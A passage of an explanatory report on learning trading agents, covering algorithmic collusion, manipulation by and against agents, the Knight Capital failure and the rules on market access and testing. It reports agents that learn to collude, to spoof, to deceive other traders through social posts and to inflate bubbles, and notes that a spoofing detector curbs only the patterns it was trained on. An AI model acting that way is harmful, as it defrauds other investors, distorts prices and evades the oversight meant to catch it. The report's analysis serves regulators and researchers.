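The agents also earned too much in noisy markets, but for a different reason. Suppose an agent's rival buys 350 shares, and the agent has correctly learned that 400 shares earn $180 on average and 300 earn $165. This example sets α to 0.1 to make the changes visible and leaves out future profits, because they depend little on the agent's order when prices are mostly noise.

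Now the noise traders happen to buy 2,000 shares, which pushes the price to $102.75. The agent's 400 shares lose $620, and its estimate for that order becomes

0.9 × $180 + 0.1 × (−$620) = $100

This is below $165, so the agent switches to 300 shares. It then gets almost no new experience with the larger order to correct the estimate.

If the noise traders had instead sold 2,000 shares, the agent would have earned $980 and its estimate would have risen to $260. That estimate is also wrong, but the agent would have kept buying 400 shares, and 20 average trades would have brought the estimate back to about $190. Overestimates therefore get corrected, but an underestimate can persist because the agent stops placing the order. Bad luck also lowers the estimates for small orders, but any given price move costs a quarter less on them, so the agent abandons them less often. Random exploration should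 correct the underestimates, but in a noisy market a few extra trials provide little information, and exploration eventually stops.

The mistake costs the agent $15 a period but raises its rival's profit by $35. When both agents make it, each earns $180 instead of $160. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity" and call punishment through prices "artificial intelligence".

The same tests gave different results in a market where noise orders were nearly as large as the agents' own. The agents there ignored unexpected price moves. When the researchers forced one agent to trade more aggressively for a period, it earned more and its rival did not respond. The agent could have kept earning more, but it returned to its old order because the value in its table for the larger order was still too low.

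### When each route appears, and who pays

The outcome depends on how much noise there is and how many investors ignore news. When few do, the market maker focuses on inferring the true value from the orders it receives. Speculators must then trade cautiously to hide what they know, and they can infer too little about each other's orders from the price to support punishment.

| Investors who ignore news | Noise | Route to collusion | Profit per agent | Competitive profit | Cartel profit |
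|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Low | Punishment | 54 | 49 | 55 |
| Many | High | Learning error | 54 | 49 | 55 |
| Few | High | Learning error | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The competitive and cartel profits are approximations calculated from the model's formulas. With few such investors, the learning error also appeared when noise was low.

The agents' profits came from other participants' losses. In the quiet market, the investors who ignored news lost 108 per period, and noise traders roughly broke even. In the noisy market with many such investors, they lost 88 per period and noise traders lost 20. The market maker broke even in both markets.

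Collusion also makes prices less accurate. If both agents in the example buy 350 shares instead of 400, the price reaches $100.70 instead of $100.80, leaving it 50 cents from the true value instead of 40. Dou and colleagues measure how informative prices are by dividing the variance of the speculators' total order by the variance of the noise traders' order. By that measure, the same change makes the price 23% less informative. Liquidity was also lower, meaning that an extra order from noise traders left the market maker with a larger unwanted position.

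Raising the number of agents from two to nine generally weakened both kinds of collusion. Agents that gave more weight to future profits colluded more in the quiet market, where collusion relied on the threat of future punishment, but not in the noisy one. More noise weakened collusion through punishment but strengthened collusion by mistake.

### Earlier evidence from product prices

The experiments build on work by Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello (2020), who had Q-learning programs set prices for competing products. Profits typically ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other did too, and both returned to high prices over the next several periods. The pricing programs could see each other's prices exactly and faced customers whose behaviour never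 changed. In the trading experiments, an agent sees only a market price that noise traders also affect.

Some researchers doubt that such price cuts are punishment. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) repeated the test and found that the programs seemed to react to each other's price changes with little understanding of the market. They had learned when to lower prices but not when to raise them.

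The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, many of which began using pricing software around 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu had no list of these stations, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices, such as more frequent adjustments. In a 2020 working paper, they estimated that adopting the software raised margins by 9% on average, but only at stations with local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did.

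Better demand forecasting does not easily explain this pattern, because it should also have helped stations without competitors. Margins also rose gradually, which *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) takes as a sign that the algorithms were learning. But the economists could not inspect the software, so they could not tell whether it used reinforcement learning or whether it learned to punish. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. Fixed rules, such as always matching a competitor's price, can also raise prices.

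Financial markets have no comparable study. In a March 2025 version of their paper, Dou and colleagues report that Gary Gensler, while chair of the SEC, said high-frequency trading programs already showed cooperative behaviour. They offer no market data to support his claim and describe their own work as a proof of concept.

### Is it collusion or ordinary trading?

Fortune (2025) described the agents as forming "price-fixing cartels". The columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to such language in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*. Brown argues that collusion means having a secret agreement, yet the economists themselves deny that there was any agreement, communication or intent.

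Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour. Under their definition, agents collude if they earn more than the competitive profit and any of them could gain briefly by deviating at the others' expense. This definition is reasonable for measuring harm, because an investor who trades at a worse price loses the same amount whether or not the agents agreed to collude.

Brown's objection has more force for the noisy market. Informed traders have always held back to avoid moving the price. Even in the example's competitive outcome, the price moves only two-thirds of the way to the true value. Agents that hold back a little more because of a learning error are not cooperating in any ordinary sense. The noisy market produces only spurious collusion, in which programs fail to discover that undercutting is profitable. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes how other researchers distinguish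 this from genuine collusion, which rests on reward and punishment.

Spurious collusion should also be easier to end, because better learning removes it. The March version includes experiments with different forgetting rates in the noisy market:

| Agent 1's α | Agent 2's α | Agent 1's Δ | Agent 2's Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

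An agent with a lower learning rate (α) averages over more experience, so a single unlucky trade misleads it less. If both agents learn badly, either owner can earn more by improving its own agent. The other owner then loses little by doing the same, and most of the collusive profit disappears.

Dou and colleagues reply that agents may avoid this competition. When they let the agents choose their own forgetting rates, the agents settled on high ones and kept earning collusive profits. But in real firms, people choose the algorithms. A trading firm that discovered a profitable improvement would probably use it even though competitors might copy it.

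### Would real agents learn this?

In workshop comments on *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Hao Yang asked whether real traders would ever train an agent for so long. If each period lasted one second, the shortest training run would take more than three years of US trading hours, and the longest about 8,500 years. Yang also pointed out that real trading conditions vary from one episode to the next, whereas the simulated market always follows the same rules.

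Dou and colleagues answer that firms already train agents in simulators before using them, as RBC does with Aiden. Two agents in the same simulator can adapt to each other for billions of periods, which gives them enough time to learn to collude, but rival funds train their agents separately. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites experiments in which collusion broke down when pricing programs met opponents they had not trained with. If the same happened to trading agents, they would have to learn to collude again in the live market, with real money and far less data.

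Separate training might not always prevent collusion. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), researchers trained a pricing program against copies of itself, then froze it and used it in an experiment. The frozen program still returned to the competitive price when prices in the previous period departed from the collusive pattern. Freezing a policy stops it from learning to collude in the live market but does not remove a punishment strategy it has already learned, so two firms that bought the same trained agent could start with compatible strategies.

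Faster learning methods also weaken the objection about training time. Q-learning treats each price as unrelated to the others, so it learns nothing about $1.51 from trying $1.50. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* studies algorithms that make use of the similar effects of neighbouring prices. In some runs, these algorithms learned to collude much faster than the programs in the 2020 study.

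Not all learning agents collude. Q-learning programs that keep exploring often enough do not, according to research reviewed in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*. Constant exploration is expensive, however, so a firm might avoid it for reasons unrelated to competition. Programs that explore mainly low prices also tend to compete. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), where sellers also bid for advertising, learning agents sometimes charged prices below the competitive level. This may be because they also kept their advertising bids low, which reduced their costs.

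Dou and colleagues found collusion in their market across a wide range of settings, including when the market maker also used Q-learning. Giving the agents more history made punishment more effective, so results from simple agents may understate the danger of collusion sustained by punishment. In the quiet market, collusion persisted when the two agents had different forgetting rates, although Δ then ranged from about 0.3 to 0.8.

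Experiments with other kinds of agent give mixed results. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, found that agents bidding to sell power sometimes kept profits above the competitive level. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes simulated auctions in which language-model sellers colluded more when they could talk to one another. How much they colluded also depended on the model and its instructions. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) examines the same question in order execution, the task Aiden performs, where agents selling the same asset change the prices their competitors receive.

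The evidence supports the claim that independent learning agents can collude, but it doesn't establish that they will in any particular market. The risk is greatest when a few similar agents interact repeatedly in stable conditions and can observe one another's actions. Local petrol markets fit this description better than markets for heavily traded shares.

### Why competition law struggles

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade, and it covers securities trading as well as goods. Competitors may legally watch one another and charge similar prices if each sets its prices independently. Prosecutors therefore look for communication or other signs of a shared plan. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding certain price quotes, which kept the gap between bid and ask prices wide.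 When the Justice Department investigated, it could listen to recordings of the dealers' phone calls.

Learning agents leave no such recordings. Their owners may never have spoken to each other, and each can truthfully say it told its agent only to maximize profit. An investigator who opened an agent's table would find 46,500 estimates of profit, with no reference to a rival.

The law could instead define collusion by how competitors behave. Joseph Harrington, an economist who studies cartels, has examined whether the law should cover any high price sustained by rewards and punishments, even without an agreement. Such a rule would be easier to apply to programs than to people, because a regulator could copy the agents into a simulator, force one to deviate and see whether the other punishes it, as Dou and colleagues did. Telling punishment from a normal reaction to new prices would be difficult.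 One possible test is whether the reaction would still make sense if it had no effect on what rivals did later.

This rule would not cover agents that collude by mistake, since they don't punish anyone. Banning accidental collusion would mean holding a firm liable because its agent learned too little, and courts would need to decide how well an agent must learn. Dou and colleagues also warn that limiting an agent's memory or complexity may prevent punishment but may also make learning errors worse.

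Existing law is better suited to cases in which competitors use the same supplier. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with the supplier as the hub and its customers as the spokes. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords, over its use of those landlords' private data. The company agreed the following year to restrict its use of such data. Trading firms that bought agents from one vendor, or pooled their data to train them, could face similar claims. If firms developed their agents separately, prosecutors would have no hub to sue. Securities law also forbids manipulation, a subject the same three economists took up in 2026, but an agent that merely trades less than it could is not obviously manipulating anything.

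## Market manipulation by learning agents and against them

Between November 2007 and March 2008, two Norwegian day traders made money by exploiting the predictable behavior of a trading program. Timber Hill, a unit of the US broker Interactive Brokers, ran the program on the Oslo stock exchange. The two men did not know each other and had noticed the same weakness independently. Norway's supreme court sets out the facts in its judgment (Norges Høyesterett, 2012).

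The program was a market maker, which offers to buy and sell the same share all day and earns the gap between its two prices. When someone bought from it, it raised both prices, which is normally sensible because a purchase can be a sign that a share is worth more. But it did this after every purchase, however small, so a trader could use a few small purchases to raise the price at which it would buy a much larger holding. Similarly, a few small sales could lower the price at which it would sell a larger amount. Traders could exploit this only in shares that few other people traded, because outside orders would have disturbed the pattern.

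Prosecutors charged one trader with 42 cases, which earned him 243,000 kroner before fees, and the other with 30, which earned him 156,442 kroner. Their combined earnings were worth about $75,000 at the time. The exchange's surveillance system raised several automatic alarms, and on March 14, 2008, the exchange paused trading in one of the shares.

### Conviction and acquittal

In October 2010 the Oslo District Court convicted both men of market manipulation. It gave them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days and confiscated 270,000 kroner in all. According to Finextra's *Norwegian day traders convicted of breaking algo and manipulating prices*, one man's lawyer conceded that his client had worked out how the algorithm would react to certain trades, but denied that this was manipulation. An appeal court acquitted both men in 2011, and the supreme court upheld the acquittal by three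 votes to two on May 2, 2012. By then Norwegian traders saw the pair as Robin Hood figures, according to AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*.

Judges on both sides thought the trades met the written definition of manipulation, because they gave misleading signals and produced artificial prices. But the majority, with some doubt, acquitted the men because Norwegian law lets courts exempt conduct that lawmakers did not mean to punish. The men had traded openly and on a small scale, and expert witnesses regarded their conduct as accepted in the market. Judge Webster, who wrote for the majority, added that a firm may knowingly choose an imperfect program because a better one would cost more than the losses. She was reluctant to make it a crime for other investors to adapt to such a program.

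Judge Tønder dissented. He saw no legitimate reason for creating an artificial price only to profit from it, and he rejected the comparison with outwitting a bad human trader. A person would soon have noticed that this way of trading kept losing money. The program could not correct itself, so the men could continue for months.

The judgment describes programmed responses and does not suggest that Timber Hill's program was a learning agent. The case still matters for learning agents because a frozen policy has the same weakness. Tønder's point could even be an argument for continuous learning, since an agent that learned from its losses might have stopped making them. But if an agent learns from other traders, they can also manipulate what it learns.

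### Misleading an agent that learns

A trading agent's data come partly from its rivals' actions, so a rival can trade in a way that teaches the agent something false and then profit from the mistake.

An agent that learns faster is easier to manipulate this way. Suppose an agent estimates how far the price usually moves after a large order, and each observation shifts the estimate 1% of the way toward the latest result. A rival would have to stage 69 such events to move the estimate halfway to a false value. If each observation shifted the estimate 10% of the way, 7 would be enough. A slower learning rate therefore gives some protection, but it also makes the agent slower to adapt to real changes in the market. The rival would also have to spend money to stage the events, and in a busy market genuine orders would dilute their effect.

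Testing each retrained version before release gives the owner time to notice manipulation, but the test may not detect it. If a rival has planted a false pattern in the recent data and the test uses data from the same period, the version that has learned the pattern may get the best score.

In 2017 Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman simulated a market in which some traders used the order book to predict prices and others ignored it. Using the book made prices more accurate and left traders better off overall. But simple fake orders misled the traders who used it, which distorted prices and reduced the total gains from trade. Traders who ignored the book were immune but gave up the information in it.

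Other experiments have attacked trained models that no longer learn. Micah Goldblum and colleagues (2020) designed small, cheap changes to order books that make networks mispredict prices. Elior Nehemya and colleagues (2020) calculated a single small disturbance that, when added to a stream of real market data, misled three trading algorithms. It also worked on later data not used to design it, and even against models whose inner workings the team could not see. Both teams worked with recorded data. A real attacker would have to pay for the orders that create the disturbance, and other traders would respond to them, so the experiments show that the models are fragile but not that an attack would be profitable.

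Even highly skilled agents can have such weaknesses. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent for KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by leading it into positions that it misjudged, although amateurs could beat the opponent. KataGo's developers then added such positions to its training. In 2024 members of the same team tested that defence and two others. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three, mostly with variations on the original trick. Retraining fixed particular errors but not the general weakness, even in a game whose rules never change.

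### What theory can promise against an opponent

The regret bound by Besbes and colleagues assumes a limit on how much the environment changes in total, but an opponent has no reason to stay within that limit.

Much depends on what the opponent can change. If it can change only the rewards, while each action still leads to the same situations as before, an agent can do almost as well in the long run as the best fixed policy. Eyal Even-Dar, Sham Kakade and Yishay Mansour proved this in 2009. The outlook is much worse if the opponent can also change which situation follows an action, as a trader does by reacting to an order. In 2021 Yi Tian, Yuanhao Wang, Tiancheng Yu and Suvrit Sra studied an agent that cannot see its opponent's actions. It plays K episodes of H decisions each. They proved that in the worst case its regret, compared with the best fixed policy in hindsight, grows at least in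 proportion to

min(√(2^H × K), K)

A combination lock illustrates why. An episode of 20 yes-or-no decisions has 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million, possible sequences. The opponent can arrange for only one of them to earn a reward, and can disguise the situations along the way so that a nearly correct attempt looks like any other. The agent then has to try one sequence after another without hints. Until K reaches about a million, the smaller term in the formula is K itself, so the agent has learned essentially nothing. At 1,000 orders a day, that stage would last more than four years.

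Tian and colleagues also proved a more encouraging result for a lower standard, the best average result that the agent can secure whatever its opponent does. Over K episodes, their algorithm's total shortfall from this standard grows only in proportion to K^(2/3), so the shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. This guarantee is of little use to an agent that chooses its own trades, which can always secure a profit of zero by staying out of the market. It is more useful to an agent like Aiden, which has to complete its client's order. The impossibility result assumes an opponent with much more control than any single trader has over a large market, so it is most relevant to thinly traded shares like those in the Timber Hill case.

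### Agents that discover manipulation

Learning agents can also manipulate markets themselves. The best-studied form is spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they trade, to give others a false impression of supply or demand. If an agent is trained to maximize profit and an order that never trades moves the price in the agent's favor, training will reinforce placing that order like any other profitable action, because the reward does not distinguish legal profits from illegal ones.

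Takanobu Mizuta (2020) showed that a trading algorithm can learn to manipulate prices without being instructed to. He used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects the most profitable strategies from a large set, then combines and alters them. Like reinforcement learning, this method improves by trial and error towards a numerical goal, though it is not reinforcement learning in the strict sense. The strategies traded in an artificial market where other traders partly followed recent price trends, and the algorithm arrived at manipulation as the best strategy.

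Álvaro Cartea, Patrick Chang and Gabriel García-Arenas (2023) worked out when a market maker's learning algorithm will manipulate the order book. A market maker that has bought too many shares wants to sell some, and misleading orders can make a sale more likely by changing how the book looks. But if someone accepts those orders, the market maker is left with an even larger position. They found that an algorithm manipulates more often if its owner tolerates more of this risk, so a setting that looks like an ordinary business choice can affect how often the agent breaks the law. Using Nasdaq order book data, they concluded that an algorithm could learn to manipulate under real market conditions. They also found that two such algorithms can learn to coordinate their manipulation.

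A trading agent can send false signals through social media posts as well as through orders. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes an experiment in which a reinforcement learning trader controlled a language model that posted on a simulated social network. Another trader based its decisions on the mood of the posts. The first trader learned to manipulate the second and raised its own profit by about 50%.

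These results complicate the search for better simulators, because a simulator with reactive traders lets an agent discover that it can deceive them. An agent trained on a plain replay of past orders cannot learn to do this.

David Byrd (2022) tried to train an agent not to spoof. He put a hand-written spoofing program into a simulated market and trained a detector to recognise its pattern of orders. He then replaced the program with an agent that only maximised profit, which discovered spoofing by itself. When the agent's behaviour began to look like spoofing, he used the detector to lower its reward and change its choices. The agent stayed profitable but earned less than it would have by spoofing.

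Byrd's method is useful because it requires only examples of spoofing, not an exact definition. However, the agent learns to avoid only what the detector can detect. An agent under pressure to earn more might find a kind of manipulation that was not among the detector's training examples, much as the new Go opponents got past defences built against the old ones.

### Planning agents and trend followers

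The agents in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's collusion experiments earned extra profit by trading less than competing agents would. Two newer works, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) and *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), describe agents that trade more than competing agents would, push the price too far and then sell.

Their model contains a few speculators who know about changes in an asset's value. It also has positive-feedback investors, who buy after the price rises and sell after it falls, and arbitrageurs, who can trade against wrong prices only to a limited extent. This limit matters because arbitrageurs with unlimited money would sell as soon as the price rose too high.

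In an invented example, news raises the value of a share from $100 to $101. Two competing speculators would push the price to about $101 and stop. Suppose instead that each buys 1,000 shares at an average of $101, pushing the price above the share's value. Trend followers see the rise and buy, and the price peaks at $103. The speculators sell all 2,000 shares to the trend followers at an average of $102 as the price falls back to $101. Each speculator makes $1,000, and the trend followers lose $2,000.

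Dou identifies two obstacles to such a scheme. First, the plan is hard to keep to once the bubble is large. If one speculator sells everything early at an average of $102.60, it makes $1,600 and leaves its partner with $400. Each therefore has an incentive to sell first, and a speculator that expects this has less reason to help inflate the price. Second, punishment is weak when no large bubble forms, because the partner can take little away from a speculator that backs out early.

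Repetition can overcome the first obstacle. In the example, a speculator gains $600 once by selling early. If the partner then refuses to join the next bubble, the early seller loses $1,000 later, so selling early is worthwhile only for a speculator who puts a low value on future profits. The agents in the simulations learned rules of this kind, basing their behaviour on whether the price had crossed certain levels. These rules resemble the price triggers that supported collusion in the earlier experiments, but Goldstein says this scheme needs more complex ones.

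It also needs agents that plan. The Q-learning agents in the collusion experiments only reacted to past results. The new ones use what Goldstein calls coupled Q-learning, which gives them some structure for anticipating how events will develop. Planning probably matters because buying a share for more than it is worth makes sense only as part of a longer plan. In the simulations, agents without planning did not produce the same rise and fall.

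When trend following was strong, the planning agents learned to exaggerate both good and bad news and to profit as the price returned to the true value. They did so without communicating. Their trading made prices more volatile and the market more fragile.

Goldstein considers the results credible for real markets because a program, unlike a person in a laboratory, cannot tell an experiment from the real thing. But that only means the program will follow the same rules in a real market, where conditions will be different. Trend followers who lost money in every bubble might quit or run out of money, and a real speculator doesn't know exactly how strongly they will respond. As with collusion, it is also uncertain whether agents trained by rival firms would coordinate as well as agents that learned together.

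Bradford De Long and colleagues showed in 1990 that well-informed speculators can profit by buying ahead of trend followers, and so make prices less stable. The new experiments add evidence that several separate programs can work out the timing of such trades together without any agreement between their owners.

Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, finds that trends can grow even without such coordination. In her model, some traders always follow the last price move, and many small profit-seeking agents decide whether to trade with them, against them or not at all. Suppose the followers' orders move the price by 1%, the price has a 60% chance of continuing in the same direction, and the fees for buying and then selling total 0.3%. An agent that trades with the followers expects to earn 1% × 0.6 − 0.3%, or 0.3%, while one that trades against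 them expects to lose 0.9%. As more agents join in, the trend becomes more persistent, which attracts others. A regulator who saw a price overshoot therefore could not assume that anyone had colluded, or even had enough market power to manipulate the price.

### An agent called a manipulator

Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, studied how different kinds of trader can be recognised. They trained three agents on hourly prices of the cryptocurrencies AAVE, ETC and SUI. Each agent could hold nothing, invest half its money or invest all of it. The basic reward was the return after costs, divided by recent volatility, with a penalty for being invested during a crash. The researchers then changed the reward for each agent and recorded when it lost more than 2% in an hour.

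| Agent | Change to the reward | Hours with large losses |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrageur | Penalties for volatility and frequent trading | Moderately frequent |
| Manipulator | Bonus for frequent trading, little weight on the future | Rarest, but in the longest runs |
| Herd-follower | Bonus for following recent price moves | Most frequent, but in the shortest runs |

Aldridge and colleagues suggest that exchanges should watch for unusual turnover and rapid cycling of orders instead of applying the same volatility limits to everyone. The experiment gives this advice little support. The agents' trades did not move prices, so the manipulator could not have manipulated the market. It traded often because it was rewarded for doing so, whereas Mizuta's and Byrd's agents discovered their behaviour while pursuing profit. The evidence is also weak. The paper mentions five training runs for each agent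 in one place and a single run in another, and one version of the arbitrageur stopped trading on two of the three currencies.

Even the herd-follower's short runs of bad periods may result from its design. In her later paper, Aldridge proves that an agent which sells half of a full position after every fall can suffer at most two bad periods in a row, because by then it has sold everything. But where such agents move prices, they prolong the falls for everyone else.

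She shows this with a simple equation:

return = β × (direction of the last move) + noise

Trend followers dominate when β (beta) is positive, and traders who bet against the last move dominate when it is negative. Suppose β is as large as the standard deviation of the noise. When trend followers dominate, the probability that a fall follows a fall is 84%, and an average run of falling prices lasts 1 ÷ 0.16, or about 6.3 periods. When the other traders dominate, the probability is 16% and an average run lasts 1.2 periods. Volatility and total turnover are exactly the same in both markets, so a limit on either would affect both markets equally.

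A regulator could tell them apart by counting how often two successive price moves go in the same direction. If β is a tenth of the noise, Aldridge's bound guarantees 95% accuracy with about 2,700 observations, or 16 weeks of hourly prices in a market that never closes. The test identifies the overall effect of trading, but not who caused it or why. In nearly two years of cryptocurrency data, a related statistic in the October study showed no significant sign that moves either continued or reversed.

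### Who is liable when nobody intended it

US futures law defines spoofing by the trader's intent to cancel an order before it is filled, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission said in 2013 that recklessness is not enough. In 2015 a jury convicted Michael Coscia, the first person criminally tried under the spoofing ban, after his programmer testified that Coscia had wanted a program that would act like a decoy and pump the market. A firm that trains an agent to make money gives no such instruction. If the agent learned to spoof without its owner's knowledge, a prosecutor would struggle to identify anyone who intended it. Other US rules cover reckless manipulation, but prosecutors would still have to show that the owner ignored an obvious risk.

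The European rules at issue in the Timber Hill case focus on effects. As Norges Høyesterett explains, lawmakers expected intent to be hard to prove, so a trade can count as manipulation even if nobody meant to manipulate. The rules therefore seem to cover learned spoofing, but the court also pointed out that a literal reading covers normal behaviour, such as splitting a large purchase into small orders to hide its size, which is partly what execution agents like Aiden are for.

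To distinguish such behaviour from manipulation, the majority looked at the circumstances, and the traders' clear intention to move the price counted against them. Intent therefore mattered, even though the law was designed to work without it. If an agent had learned the same trades by itself, its owner might have had an even better defence than the two traders did.

Scholars have proposed several ways to close the gap. Goldstein thinks rules based on communication or intent may no longer suit markets with autonomous programs. Mizuta suggests requiring developers of trading agents to prevent the agents from manipulating markets. The lawyer Yavar Bathaee proposed in 2018 that courts should demand less proof of intent when an owner lets an opaque program act with little supervision, and more when people supervise it closely.

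An obligation on the owner has a practical advantage over a search for intent. If liability depends only on intent, a firm is safest when it never examines what its agent has learned. If the law required firms to test for manipulation, they could use the same kind of simulated market in which Byrd's agent learned to spoof, and a firm that released an agent after a bad result would struggle to claim ignorance. The owner is best placed to run the test because it controls the reward, the training and the decision to release. A developer who sells a ready-made agent should share the duty if the buyer cannot inspect or retrain it.

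Such tests would work best for spoofing, which is visible in one agent's orders. The bubbles in the planning experiments are harder to detect because every trade is real and the harm comes from what several agents do together, so a firm that tested its agent alone might find nothing wrong. Supervisors would have to compare trading across firms, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that records coordination between different firms' agents in a live market.

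## Rules, kill switches and the risk that many agents act alike

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million after a botched software update. The program that failed, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It followed fixed instructions, but a learning agent can fail in the same way, because retraining it also means installing a new version on computers that trade with real money. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

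### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The New York Stock Exchange was launching a program for small investors' orders that morning, and Knight had written code so that its customers could take part. From July 27, its technicians installed the code in stages on the eight servers that ran SMARS. Knight intended the code to replace Power Peg, an old function it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

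When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag still activated Power Peg. That function had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, so the function no longer stopped when the parent order was complete.

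SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second for 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion short. It eventually lost roughly $10 million for every minute the program ran. Other investors suffered too, as prices moved by more than 10% in 37 of the stocks while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

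Knight had a chance to prevent the losses. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30, because staff did not normally read such messages. Once the losses started, the engineers tried to fix the problem while SMARS kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg there as well.

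Going back to an earlier version is a standard remedy for a bad update, and Nasdaq keeps every past version of its order timer's network. At Knight the remedy backfired because the meaning of the flag had changed. Trained networks have the same weakness, since an old network will misread prices if the data supplier has started sending them in cents instead of dollars. A firm therefore has to test an old version on current inputs before going back to it.

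### The limits that were missing

Knight checked orders before they reached SMARS but did not compare the orders SMARS sent out with those it had received. Knight's price cap blocked orders priced more than 9.5% away from the best bid or ask, but did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as the 212 orders had. The cap would also have let through any number of unwanted orders at ordinary prices.

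The unwanted shares accumulated in an account that had a $2 million limit, but no program enforced it. If the position grew steadily to its final $6.65 billion, it passed the limit in less than a second. Senior staff saw it growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. They could not tell where the shares were coming from, because the account held positions from several sources.

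If Knight had instead set a firm-wide limit of $100 million that automatically blocked further orders, SMARS would have reached it after about 41 seconds at the same steady pace. The actual loss was about 7% of the position, so a proportional loss would have been about $7 million. Knight had survived a loss of that size less than a year earlier, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to set live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed only that system, and the SEC criticised it for not asking whether other systems needed better controls.

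A hard limit of this kind, like the limits on Nasdaq's timer, works even if no one understands the agent's policy. It is less effective against an agent that loses money slowly, or one that harms other traders without building up a large position, as a spoofing agent can.

### What US brokers must do

Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under its market access rule. The rule, adopted in November 2010, covers brokers that trade on exchanges for themselves or for customers, and customers who direct their own trading through a broker's connection.

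Under the rule, a broker needs automatic controls that block orders that would take a customer or the firm itself over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders with an obviously wrong price or size and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight's chief executive had signed a statement that the firm had "processes" for complying, but the SEC did not accept this as the required certification.

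It is less clear whether new weights need a new test. The rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed", and the provisions the SEC applied to Knight do not list which changes require testing. The SEC faulted Knight for poor control over what ran on its live servers, and new weights can change an agent's orders as much as new code can. A firm would therefore have a weak argument for skipping tests on the grounds that retraining replaces only data and leaves the code alone. But Knight's program did not learn, so the case does not settle how thoroughly a broker must test each new version of a network.

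### What EU trading firms must do

The European Union has more detailed requirements in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which lawyers call RTS 6. It has applied since January 2018 to investment firms whose programs decide such things as the timing, price or quantity of orders with little or no human involvement. It did not apply to Knight, but many of its requirements match a failure there:

| Requirement in RTS 6 | Knight in August 2012 |
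|---|---|
| A person chosen by senior management authorises each new algorithm and each substantial update | No second person checked the installation |
| The firm tests algorithms in an environment separate from live trading | Knight did not retest Power Peg after moving its counter |
| The system shuts down after a set number of repeated executions until a person restarts it | SMARS kept sending orders after customers' orders were complete |
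| Monitoring systems raise alerts within five seconds of a problem | The main monitoring screen sent no alerts |
| A kill function can cancel all outstanding orders at once | Staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system |
| The firm reviews its systems every year, including at twice the busiest recent volumes | Reviews did not consider that SMARS might malfunction |

Firms must also limit the price, value and number of an algorithm's orders. Before releasing an algorithm, they must cap the positions it can hold, the number of securities it can trade and the number of exchanges it can use.

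The kill function cancels outstanding orders but does not reverse completed trades. By the time anyone at Knight understood the problem, the firm owned billions of dollars of shares. Besides cancelling orders, it would have had to stop SMARS from sending new ones and then find buyers for the shares.

### Whether new weights count as a change

RTS 6 requires authorisation for a "substantial update" and a review before any "material change" to live trading systems. It does not specify whether a change to a neural network's weights counts as either, so the answer depends largely on how a firm and its regulator interpret the terms.

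If every new set of weights counts, a firm can still use gated retraining, but a person has to sign off each version. Nasdaq's automatic comparison of new and old versions would not be enough by itself for an EU investment firm. Continuous learning would be practically impossible, since an agent that updates after every trade might need thousands of approvals a day. If weights never count, a firm could test an agent once and then let it learn to behave quite differently. Neither reading fits the regulation's purpose of preventing algorithms from behaving in unintended ways or contributing to disorderly markets. A better criterion is how much the agent's behaviour has changed.

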